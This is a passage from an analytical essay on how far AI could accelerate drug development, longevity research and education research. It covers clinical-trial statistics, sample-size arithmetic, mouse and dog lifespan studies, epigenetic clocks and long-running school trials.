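| Phase I | A little over 2 years | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | About 3½ years | 28% | 13 |
| Phase III | A little over 3 years | 55% | 7 |
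| Regulator's review | A little over 1 year | 92% | 6.7 |

That final 6.7% is the lowest overall rate Norstella has recorded. Many people still quote a benchmark of 10%, but Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that earlier calculations covered too few years and used a biased method, so these totals are best treated as approximate. Among the trial phases, Phase II has the lowest success rate. This is when drugs first have to work in patients, which fits Scannell's view that laboratory tests predict human results poorly.

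The median drug took 10 years to get through clinical development in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). That is longer than the 7 to 8 years that Amodei and OpenAI use. There is also no sign of a recent speed-up, since the median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

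Estimates of the cost of bringing a drug to market vary widely, mostly because they count different things. IntuitionLabs' *What It Actually Costs to Bring a Drug to Market* (2026) cites an American government study that put average direct spending at $173 million per drug. Including failed drugs raises the average to $516 million, and adding the cost of tying up the money for years raises it to $879 million. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* gives a figure of $2.67 billion for 2025, including failures, for twenty of the biggest drug companies. The figure for 2010 was $1.19 billion, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*. In the government study, failures account for two thirds of spending before the cost of capital, so AI that picked only drugs that would succeed could cut that spending per drug to about a third.

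### Which parts of a trial could go faster

To set up a trial, the company writes a plan, gets permission and signs up hospitals. The hospitals then recruit patients, treat them and follow their progress, and the company analyses the results. More time passes between trials while the company decides whether to continue and prepares the next one.

| Part | What AI could do | What money could do | What law could do |
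|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and approval | Draft the plan and the application, choose hospitals | Prepare many hospitals at once | Replace two reviews with one |
| Recruitment | Search medical records for suitable patients | Pay for more hospitals and staff | Accept trials with fewer patients |
| Treatment and follow-up | Very little, unless the drug itself works faster | Enrol more people, so that enough strokes or fractures happen sooner | Accept an earlier measurement in place of the final outcome |
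| Analysis | Most of the work | Little | Let regulators read data as they arrive |
| Gaps between trials | Plan the next trial early | Start the next trial before the results are in | Allow one trial to cover two phases |

Recruitment is the part of a trial that the industry most wants to shorten. Median enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that cancer trials recruited faster but made up a larger share of the total. AI can find suitable patients whom a busy doctor would miss, but it can't increase the number who exist, and Deloitte notes that several companies often compete for the same cancer patients.

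The gaps between trials have nothing to do with biology. They added up to 32 months per drug in 2022 and 17 months in 2024, according to IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, then grew by 3 months in 2025. So companies can nearly halve this waiting when they want to, without powerful AI.

In a ten-year programme with three trials that each take the median time to enrol, recruitment takes about 49 months and the gaps about 20. By a rough calculation, halving recruitment and removing the gaps would cut the programme to a little over six years. That would be a very large improvement by the industry's standards, but still far from one year.

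### The argument over one-year trials

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, told Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei said he had made the same point in his 2024 essay, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which Asimov Press published in reply, combines these remarks and presents the one-year figure as Amodei's own prediction. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, misquotes him, but it is fair to challenge him on this point. His 2024 essay does describe delays of about one year "end-to-end for a drug" as compatible with his forecast, which is bolder than anything he said to Patel. He argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work.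 The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to show that it is worth taking.

Teslo replies that this mistakes a trial's chance of success for its speed. A better drug is more likely to succeed, but hospitals still have to recruit the patients, ship the vials and wait for the results.

The rates in the first table show what she means. If 100 drugs enter Phase I, companies run 100 Phase I trials, 47 Phase II trials and 13 Phase III trials (counting one per drug per phase) to get 6.7 approvals, or 24 trials per approval. Suppose AI doubles the Phase II success rate to 56%. The same 100 drugs then lead to 173 trials and 13.3 approvals, or 13 trials per approval. Companies get nearly twice as many approvals per trial, but every successful drug still takes ten years.

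Her distinction is a little too sharp, though, because patients care about when a treatment for their disease arrives, and that may depend on earlier failures. Suppose researchers try three drugs for a disease, one after another, learning from each, and each fails after four years. If a fourth drug then succeeds in ten years, the treatment arrives after 22 years. If the first had worked, it would have arrived after ten. A better success rate therefore saves time when drugs are tried one after another, and Amodei does count on needing only "a few tries". When several companies test their drugs at the same time, a better success rate saves money and means fewer patients are needed for trials, but it saves little time.

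Most AI systems for drug development learn from cells and animals, and Teslo also doubts they will ever predict human results with near-certainty without much more data from people. Only trials produce those data, so she wants many more small, early trials that researchers can learn from quickly. Her argument is convincing for diseases in which animal results are misleading. She adds that existing trial data are scattered among the companies that paid for them, and that AI could learn from these data immediately if the companies shared them.

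Osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle, is her best evidence that good drugs aren't enough. Rats without ovaries provide an excellent animal test for the disease, and 84% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Phase III trials in osteoporosis typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* quotes a drug executive who met the same problem. When he offered a promising candidate to a large company, it told him it already had "more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute".

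### What a larger effect does to a trial

Amodei's strongest point is that a very good drug needs a smaller trial. For a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups,

patients per group ≈ 21 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The 21 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of declaring a useless drug effective and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect: 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ≈ 21. Because d is squared, doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter.

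The table uses the example of a drug for high blood pressure and assumes a standard deviation of 15 points. It also assumes that the trial needs 6 months of set-up, 12 months of treatment and 3 months of analysis, and that hospitals recruit 65 patients a month. At that rate, enrolment for the weakest drug takes about as long as the industry median.

| Fall in blood pressure | Patients in total | Months to recruit them | Length of trial, in months | Length if AI makes set-up and analysis instant |
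|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,050 | 16 | 37 | 28 |
| 6 points | 262 | 4 | 25 | 16 |
| 12 points | 66 | 1 | 22 | 13 |

Doubling the drug's effect shortens the trial by a year, but doubling it again saves only three more months, because by then most of the trial is spent treating patients. Even with a very effective drug and instant paperwork, the trial lasts 13 months, and it is one of three.

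Trials that count events, such as fractures, follow a similar formula:

patients per group ≈ 10.5 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of patients who have the event in each group. Suppose 3% of women on the standard treatment break a bone within three years. Testing a drug that lowers this to 2% takes a trial of about 10,200 people, which is near the bottom of Teslo's range. Testing one that lowers it from 3% to 0.5% takes only about 1,150.

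That company could also use the stronger drug to run a shorter trial instead of a smaller one. If fractures happen at a steady rate and the drug works from the start, a trial of about 3,500 people could show the benefit after one year. A large effect can therefore shorten a trial, but only if the benefit appears quickly, which rules out drugs that strengthen bone gradually.

Safety limits how small and short a trial can be. If none of the patients who take a drug has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of patients. That is 9% for the 33 people who take the best blood pressure drug in the table and 0.6% for the 525 who take the weakest. A drug that millions of people will take for decades needs the larger trial however well it works, and some harms only appear after years. A dying cancer patient may accept much more uncertainty, which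 is one reason cancer drugs can reach patients with less evidence.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how long development can take even when design takes almost no time. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer had an injection in mid-March, Phase III began in late July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in mid-December. Design took two days out of about eleven months, so a perfect AI designer would have saved at most two days.

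Those two days relied on years of earlier work on mRNA and on related coronaviruses. AI might well have shortened that earlier work, which has not yet been done for most diseases.

Testing and authorisation took the rest of the eleven months, which was still extraordinarily fast. Governments paid for trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could overlap the trial phases and make doses in advance. Regulators reviewed the data as they came in. Many people volunteered, and infections were common. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people given the placebo fell ill with Covid, compared with 8 given the vaccine.

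With an effect that large, the formula above suggests that about 3,300 people would have been enough. But the companies couldn't know the size of the effect in advance, and a bigger trial reaches the necessary number of infections sooner. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and adding volunteers could not have shortened that wait.

Amodei writes that regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. Two months after the first injection, Moderna had at most antibody measurements from a few dozen volunteers, so regulators would have had to approve the vaccine without knowing how many infections it prevented. In a pandemic that might have been the right choice, and in hindsight it would have saved many lives. Approving drugs that early is harder to defend as a general rule, because most drugs that look good at that point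 later fail.

The vaccine example partly supports Amodei, since it shows that a year is possible. But several reasons for that speed had nothing to do with the quality of the vaccine. Few chronic diseases have outcomes that appear within weeks, and governments rarely pay for factories before they know a drug works.

### AI-designed drugs so far

According to Transformer, no drug that its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. The best evidence on earlier stages comes from *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), which compares small drug companies that use AI with similar companies that don't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I, well above the rate for the companies without AI. Phase II success rates were about the same for both groups, and too few AI-enabled drugs had completed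 Phase III to compare.

If a 75% success rate in Phase I held up and the later rates stayed at Norstella's averages, 10.6% of drugs would reach the market instead of 6.7%. That would be a real gain, though the estimate relies on a small group of drugs. The Phase II result matters more for Amodei's forecast, because he expects drugs that work much better. That result is also what one would expect, since most of these companies use AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already know, which can make the molecule safer but doesn't make the target any better.

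Rentosertib is a rarer case because Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the drug's target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging because patients with this disease normally get worse, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the margins of error overlapped.

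Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021 after about 18 months of work, which is very fast. The trials since then have taken over five years, and Phase III began in September 2026. At the usual pace, approval would come around 2031, ten years after the company chose the molecule. So far AI seems to have shortened the work before trials and left the rest about as long as it was.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along, with successful Phase III results in late 2025. Whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable, because its designers combined machine learning with physics simulations and other companies had already shown that its target works. Deloitte says that big savings of time and money from AI across the industry have "not yet been realised at scale", and blames companies for testing AI one department at a time.

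### Changing the rules

Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some tests. His examples include predicting whether a drug is toxic, choosing the dose, and replacing the patients in the comparison group with simulated ones. Teslo would rather make early trials easier to start. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most of them and the company only notifies the regulator, whereas in the United States both an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the plan. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian hospitals can start trials about twice as fast.

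Governments have begun to shorten regulatory review. In 2025 China introduced a 30-working-day review, half the usual limit, for trial applications for some innovative drugs. Britain rewrote its trial regulations to combine ethical and regulatory review in a single process from April 2026. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, which aim to cut the final review from 10–12 months to one or two. If a drug could benefit from all these changes, it might save about a year out of ten. The FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, according to Roland.

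Simulated comparison groups could save more, at least in theory. If a model could predict exactly how untreated patients would fare, the trial would need only a quarter as many people. Having no second group would halve the number, and removing the random error that group adds would halve it again. The trial of the weakest blood pressure drug in the table would then need 262 people instead of 1,050 and take 25 months instead of 37.

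But if the model predicted blood pressures 3 points too high, a useless drug would appear to lower blood pressure by 3 points. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) therefore asks regulators to check such models against the outcomes of real patients, and to require a randomised trial when nothing else can settle the question. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 12 points could still look effective despite an error of 3, but a trial of that drug needs only 66 people. Simulated patients would save the most time in trials of weak drugs, where small errors in the model matter most.

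## Longevity research, where the outcome takes a lifetime

Researchers can learn within a couple of years whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The direct test of whether a treatment for ageing makes people live longer is to give it to some people and not to others, then compare how many in each group die. If the participants are healthy and middle-aged, this may take decades.

### The case for a doubled lifespan

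Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan, to about 150 years. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so compressing a century of progress into a decade might double it again. He sees no sign that humans are near a biological limit, since some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles live for 200 years. At Davos in January 2025 he said a doubling was "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

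The 20th-century rise in life expectancy is a poor guide to future gains because much of it came from preventing deaths in childhood. Amodei acknowledges this but expects science to continue the trend by other means. Life expectancy rose much less for older people. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, so another century at that pace would add about six years.

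Curing diseases one at a time would not double the lifespan either. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add about eight years of life. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, so by the same arithmetic, curing all of it would add about two and a half years. Adding 75 years would require cutting the death rate at every age to about 1/650 of its current level. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on treatments that slow ageing itself.

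He thinks longevity research may most need reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that quickly show how fast someone is ageing. Without them, researchers have to wait for deaths to get the results of each experiment. He wants the biomarkers to be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

### Miller's two objections

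Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* (2026) that even an AI far cleverer than people couldn't solve ageing quickly.

Miller's first objection is that AI lacks the data it would need. Companies trained their image and language models on billions of real pictures and texts, not on academic papers about them. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens inside human bodies, molecule by molecule, across people of different ages, sexes and genes. Miller guesses we have about 0.01% of the data an AI would need, and says collecting the rest would require the consent of millions of people.

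The other objection is that feedback can be slow. Developers can improve an image model using people's judgements of its pictures, which take seconds to make, but it may take decades to learn whether a treatment worked and what else it did to the body.

Someone who replied to Miller suggested several faster sources of feedback. An AI could run trillions of experiments on human tissue in tiny devices. It could learn from *C. elegans*, a worm that lives for a few weeks, and from zebrafish engineered to get cancer within two to four weeks. It could test repairs on the bodies that more than 20,000 people a year donate to science. With enough computing power, it might simulate human biology from the atoms up and run decades-long trials on a computer. Miller replied that this "builds assumption on top of assumption", and that biology has no basic laws that would let anyone simulate a body the way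 physicists simulate the weather.

The data objection is weaker than the feedback objection, because enough money and organisation could reduce the shortage of data. Cells on a chip can show within a week that a drug is toxic, but not that a 50-year-old who takes it will reach 100. Worms grow old and die, so they can test effects on lifespan, but they are very different from humans. Simulating a 30-year trial may be possible in principle, because atoms obey known laws, but to check the simulation, researchers would need some people who had taken the treatment for 30 years.

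Another of Miller's critics accepted that slow real-world experiments might be unavoidable, but still expected AI to need a decade at most. How plausible that is depends partly on how quickly a trial can detect a change in how long people live.

### How many deaths a trial needs

In a trial that measures survival, the information comes almost entirely from the participants who die. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and the same 5% risk of a false alarm as the blood pressure trials in the last section, but an 80% chance of detecting a real effect instead of 90%. Then

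deaths needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln h)²

where h is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group, and 31.4 is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)². If the treatment cuts the death rate by 20%, h is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. (A 90% chance would take about 840.)

The formula doesn't include the number of participants, so the deaths can come from a few people over many years or from many people over a short time. At a death rate of 2% a year, which is typical at about age 70, about 60 of 3,000 people die each year, so reaching 630 deaths takes roughly ten years. With 30,000 people, it takes about one year. People in their forties die at about a tenth of that rate, so even with 30,000 of them it takes roughly ten years.

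The table gives a more detailed calculation, which accounts for participants aging during the trial and for the treated group dying more slowly.

| Cut in death rate | Deaths needed | 3,000 people aged about 70 | 30,000 people aged about 70 | 3,000 people aged about 40 | 30,000 people aged about 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 30 years | 4 years | 56 years | 20 years |
| 20% | 630 | 9 years | 1 year | 29 years | 8 years |
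| 50% | 65 | 1.4 years | 2 months | 9 years | 1.4 years |

Trials of treatments that work in old people can be much shorter if they enroll more participants. The larger trial needn't cost vastly more, since treating 30,000 people for one year takes the same 30,000 person-years as treating 3,000 people for ten, though recruiting the larger group is much more work.

A very strong treatment would also show its effect quickly. If a drug cut the death rate enough for people to live to 150, deaths among treated 70-year-olds would almost stop, and a trial of 3,000 people would reveal this within a few months. Miller is therefore too pessimistic in saying that human trials can't be rushed. But such a trial would show only that the drug works at 70. It would take decades to learn whether it still worked at 100 or 130.

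Adding participants can't replace a long trial when people must start a treatment young and its effect is slow to appear. Suppose a drug prevents a kind of damage that starts in people's forties and kills them in their seventies. A trial of 300,000 people aged 40 would soon collect 630 deaths, but the damage that the drug prevents would have caused almost none of them, so the drug would look useless.

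Short trials also miss harms that appear late. A one-year trial won't detect kidney damage that a drug causes after 15 years, even with a million participants. The risk might be acceptable for a 75-year-old, because the benefit comes first. It is much harder to accept for a healthy 40-year-old, who would take the drug for longer and has less to gain in the near term.

### What the mouse studies have found

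Researchers can measure a mouse's whole lifespan in about three years. The best evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which the US National Institute on Aging has supported since 2004. Three laboratories test each drug at the same time on genetically varied mice of both sexes, and the programme publishes every result, including failures.

In *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone*, Strong, Nelson and colleagues (2025) report on six drugs that mice started taking in the 2021 round. Half of the untreated males had died by 794 days and half of the untreated females by 870. Three of the drugs lengthened the median life of males by 5–9%, and none helped females. Including earlier rounds, 17 of 66 drugs have succeeded in about two decades. Five drugs shortened the lives of females.

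Rapamycin, which transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems, had the largest effect of any single drug. It raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026). (This is the biologist Richard Miller, not the Miller whose argument appears above.) Combining rapamycin with the diabetes drug acarbose raised median lifespan by 29% in males. These gains are large but well short of a doubling.

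The ITP could test far more drugs at once if it had more mice, and AI could choose better candidates. But the report on the 2021 round took four years to appear. If each round's drugs depend on the last round's results, only two or three rounds fit in a decade. One way to shorten the rounds is to start with older mice. Rapamycin works about as well when mice start taking it in late middle age, so a laboratory that kept a stock of 20-month-old mice could see most of the result in about 15 months.

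Two of the ITP's findings show why researchers have to follow the animals until they die. Mitoglitazone lengthened the median life of males by about 9%, but the benefit faded with age and the longest-lived tenth did not live significantly longer. Canagliflozin lengthened the lives of males but shortened those of females who started it at 16 months. Austad and colleagues suspect that the drug becomes toxic in old females, who have about 20 times as much of it in their blood as young males do.

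### From worms to mice to people

Gains in lifespan tend to be smaller in longer-lived animals. Changing a single gene in *C. elegans* can more than double the worm's lifespan, while mutations that disrupt related growth signals in mice typically add 20–40%. The diabetes drug metformin lengthened the average life of worms by up to 36% and of mice by 6–20%, according to mindbodygreen's *Could This Common Diabetes Drug Actually Change How We Age?*. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* (2016) describes tests of metformin, with and without rapamycin, by the Interventions Testing Program (ITP). Metformin alone was not among the program's successes.

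Mice also die of different causes than people do. About 80% of the ITP's mice die of cancer, so a drug that only delays cancer could look like a drug against ageing. A drug that made mice live 25% longer by preventing tumours would extend human lives by much less. Austad and colleagues think rapamycin does more than delay cancer, because treated mice also had less age-related damage in the heart, liver and tendons.

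Monkeys are closer to people, but studying them takes decades. Two long-running studies of rhesus macaques tested calorie restriction, the oldest way of lengthening rodents' lives. Monkeys that ate less lived longer in one study but not in the other, perhaps because the second study's comparison group was leaner to begin with. Another pair of studies to settle the matter would also take decades, even if an AI designed them.

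### Trials in dogs

Dogs are a useful compromise because they share people's homes and many of their diseases but age much faster. The American company Loyal is testing a daily pill, LOY-002, on more than 1,300 dogs in a placebo-controlled trial called STAY, which can follow each dog for up to four years. ConsumerAffairs' *A pill to help dogs live longer moves closer to FDA approval* reports that the pill is intended for dogs that are at least 10 years old and weigh at least 14 pounds. If a fifth of such dogs die each year, a group of 1,300 would have 630 deaths in three to four years.

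Loyal may be able to sell the pill before it knows whether the pill extends dogs' lives. American law lets companies sell some animal drugs under conditional approval, which requires full evidence of safety but only a "reasonable expectation" that the drug works. The FDA had accepted Loyal's evidence on both points by December 2025 but still had to review manufacturing, according to Infobae's *La pastilla que promete extender la vida de los perros avanza* (2026). Conditional approval can last up to five years while the company finishes its trial. Dogs would get the pill sooner, but collecting the evidence about lifespan would take just as long.

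The Dog Aging Project, an academic study, is testing rapamycin in dogs in a trial called TRIAD. It plans to enrol 580 dogs for three years each, and the first two dogs have finished, according to the Colorado Veterinary Medical Association's *Can Rapamycin Slow Aging in Dogs?*. The trial was still running in March 2026, according to the Dog Aging Project's *The 20-Year Dog* (2026). It has not yet reported whether rapamycin makes dogs live longer.

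### The metformin trial that hasn't started

The best-known plan for a human trial is Targeting Aging with Metformin, or TAME. It would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 American research centres for six years. Researchers took the plan to the FDA in 2015 and the agency agreed to it, according to Fight Aging!'s *Discussing the State of the TAME Clinical Trial, Metformin to Slow Aging* (2022).

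At a death rate of 2% a year, about 360 of 3,000 people would die in six years, enough to detect a cut in deaths of about 26% but not 20%. The TAME trial therefore also counts new cases of diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. If 5% of participants a year died or developed one of these diseases, the trial could detect a cut of about 20% in these events. This is a less direct test of whether a drug lengthens life, because a drug could delay the diseases without doing so.

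More than a decade after the FDA agreed, the American Federation for Aging Research was still seeking donors to launch the trial, according to its official page, *The TAME Trial*. The trial would cost $45–70 million, according to MedPath's *A cheap drug may slow down aging*, and no company stands to profit from paying for it because metformin is a cheap generic drug. A lack of funding, rather than a shortage of intelligence, delayed TAME, which would have finished by now if it had started soon after the meeting.

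However, metformin may not have been the best choice. An early study found that people with diabetes who took it seemed to outlive people without diabetes, but later research has not consistently found the same. mindbodygreen also reports that in a trial of adults with metabolic syndrome (a cluster of risk factors such as high blood sugar), metformin prevented diabetes but not cancer, heart disease or death.

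### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can get an answer sooner by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. Blood pressure is a good one. In more than a hundred trials, drugs that lowered it by 10 points cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. If a new drug of a familiar kind lowers blood pressure, doctors can therefore reasonably trust it before trials show that it prevents strokes.

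Irregular heartbeats are a well-known example of a misleading surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared these drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate, because they could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms.

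A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. Grey hair predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter standard, that the marker must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In the CAST trial, the marker did not reflect the drugs' harm. Nobody can check every route by which a drug might act, so researchers usually look at many past trials and ask whether the treatments that changed the marker most also changed the outcome most.

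CAST revealed the mistake within months because its patients were very ill. If 1,500 healthy people in their forties took an ageing drug that raised their death rate by the same proportion, the same number of deaths would take more than a decade to accumulate.

### Do ageing clocks predict death?

Epigenetic clocks are the leading candidates for a surrogate in ageing research. Chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA, and their pattern changes as people get older. A clock is a formula that estimates age or the speed of ageing from the pattern in a blood sample.

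The first epigenetic clocks, from the early 2010s, were trained to predict how many years someone had lived. A perfect clock of this kind would give everyone their actual age and no information about their health. Later clocks, such as GrimAge, were trained on data about who died, while DunedinPACE was trained on how quickly people's bodies changed over the years.

The later clocks do predict death. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* (Kuo, Moore and colleagues, 2026) followed 699 people from two towns near Florence, 396 of whom died over 24 years. After adjusting for age and sex, a GrimAge score one standard deviation higher at the start was associated with a 38% higher risk of death. Horvath's clock, one of the first, barely predicted death. *GrimAge and GrimAge2 Age Acceleration effectively predict mortality risk* studied Americans who gave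 blood between 1999 and 2002 and also found that only a few of the many clocks predicted death consistently.

Kuo and colleagues then tested whether the speed at which a person's clock advanced helped predict death beyond what a single reading could. On its own, speed predicted death for only two of the seven clocks, but it did so for most of them after adjusting for the starting value. This is useful evidence that clocks respond to changes in health, but illness could both speed up a clock and kill the patient, so slowing the clock might not help.

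An extra year on an epigenetic clock is also linked to a smaller increase in the risk of death than an extra year of real age. *Telomere Length, Epigenetic Age Acceleration, and Mortality Risk in US Adult Populations* cites a review of 23 articles, which found that an extra five years on a clock was associated with an 8–15% higher risk of death. Five extra years of real age raise the risk by more than 50%. If the relationship were causal, a drug that made people's clocks read five years younger would add perhaps one or two years to their lives.

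### Does changing a clock change lifespan?

Researchers do not yet know how epigenetic clocks, which estimate aging from chemical marks on DNA, respond to treatment. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far to find out in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*. They collected 51 studies of drugs, diets, supplements and medical procedures, with blood samples from before and after treatment, and calculated the same 16 clocks for each. Nineteen treatments lowered the clocks' readings, and 13 of those results held after a correction for multiple tests. Five treatments raised the readings. DunedinPACE, one of the clocks, fell in 16 studies and rose in one.

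This involves circular reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues decide which clocks respond best by assuming that treatments people hope will slow ageing really do so, and they use the clocks to decide which treatments look promising. They put more trust in a result when several clocks and more than one study agree, which reduces chance findings. But clocks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Sehgal and colleagues say it is still unclear whether short-term changes in the clocks lead to longer lives.

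Metformin was among the drugs that moved the clocks most strongly, yet it didn't prevent deaths in the trial of adults with metabolic syndrome. So a lower clock reading isn't enough to conclude that a drug will lengthen life. This doesn't prove that the clocks are wrong, because the two results come from different groups of people and the trial may have been too small or too short to find a modest benefit.

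Having so many clocks makes it easy to find a favourable result. If a useless treatment were tested on 16 unrelated clocks, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 56% chance that at least one showed an effect. Real clocks overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a company could still report only the clock that made its product look good. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* recommends believing a result only if the more reliable clocks respond, clocks trained on deaths or the pace of ageing also respond, and several clocks change in the same direction.

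Genetic evidence also gives little reason to think that the clocks measure causes. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a study that looked for places on the DNA where methyl groups affect health or lifespan, and found that none of the existing clocks included unusually many of them.

AI could make this worse. If it searched a million compounds for the one that lowered GrimAge most, it might well pick one that changes the methyl groups without affecting ageing. This is another example of the problem of low predictive validity.

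The evidence from mice is more encouraging, because researchers know which treatments lengthen their lives. *Graded Calorie Restriction Causes Graded Slowing of Epigenetic Ageing in Mice* found that the less the mice ate, the more slowly their methylation changed. *LivAge*, a clock that estimates age from gene activity in mice, gave younger ages to most of the long-lived mutants and to mice that had eaten less for eight months, but not to mice that had eaten less for two months. Eight months is more than a quarter of a mouse's life, so even a good marker may take months to respond.

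### How much old blood samples can help

To validate a clock fully, researchers need many treatments for which they know both the change in the clock and the change in death rates. A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect a 20% cut in deaths, so ten trials need about 6,300. With 30,000 old people per treatment, the ten trials could run in parallel and finish in little more than a year, but they would need 300,000 participants. The result would apply to old people and to treatments that act quickly, so researchers would still have to guess whether the clock works for a drug meant for 40-year-olds.

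Old studies can supply some of this data immediately. Participants in the Italian study first gave blood in 1998, more than a decade before the first widely used clocks existed. Because the samples survived, researchers could apply the new clocks to them and look up who had died since. AI could do the same for every usable collection in the world and test thousands of new clocks without waiting for participants to age.

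But cohorts of this kind can't show whether slowing people's clocks would have changed who died. The best source of evidence on that is finished trials of treatments known to save lives, such as blood pressure drugs and statins. If the organisers kept blood cells from before and during treatment, researchers could check whether the clocks slowed most in the trials that prevented the most deaths. But many trials kept only blood plasma, which contains very little DNA, or took only one sample.

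Even if a clock passed this test, we could trust it only for treatments like those in the old trials. A drug that slowed ageing in a new way could also cause new kinds of harm, as the heart-rhythm drugs did. Austad and colleagues have identified 12 changes that slow-ageing mice seem to share, whether the cause is a drug, a diet or a mutation, and propose looking for the same changes in dogs, monkeys and people. The ITP also stores tissue from mice that were given either successful or failed drugs and killed at 22 months, before most of their litter-mates die. A marker that distinguished the successful drugs from the failed ones would save years of mouse experiments, but its first human test would still have to wait for people to die.

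## Education research, where results appear decades later

A trial on ageing can enrol 70-year-olds and produce results within a few years. A trial of a better primary school has to enrol children, and most of the intended benefits, such as a decent job, good health and sound judgement, appear only once they have grown up. In the meantime, researchers mostly report test scores. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, complains that studies typically report a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, when people want to know whether the children will find better jobs and avoid poverty.

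### Children followed into adulthood

The longest-running evidence comes from the Perry Preschool Project in Ypsilanti, Michigan. From 1962, researchers divided 123 poor Black children with low IQ scores into two groups, mostly at random, and gave one group a preschool class every weekday and a weekly home visit. At age 5, the preschool children were more than 10 IQ points ahead. By age 8 the lead had almost gone, and anyone who stopped measuring then would have concluded that the programme had failed. When the participants were 40, researchers found that 77% of the preschool group had finished high school, compared with 60% of the others. The preschool group's median earnings were $20,800 a year, against $15,300 for the others, and police had arrested 36% of them five or more times, against 55% of the others. With only 123 people, the true differences could be much smaller, and the researchers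 moved a few children between the groups after the initial assignment.

Starting in 1985, Tennessee's Project STAR randomly assigned about 11,500 children in 79 schools to classes of 13–17 or 22–25 pupils, from kindergarten to third grade. Pupils in small classes scored nearly 5 percentile points higher on tests, but most of that lead had faded by eighth grade. In 2011 the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues matched the pupils to their tax records. Those from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be at college at age 20, but at 27 they earned about the same as pupils from larger classes, give or take a few per cent.

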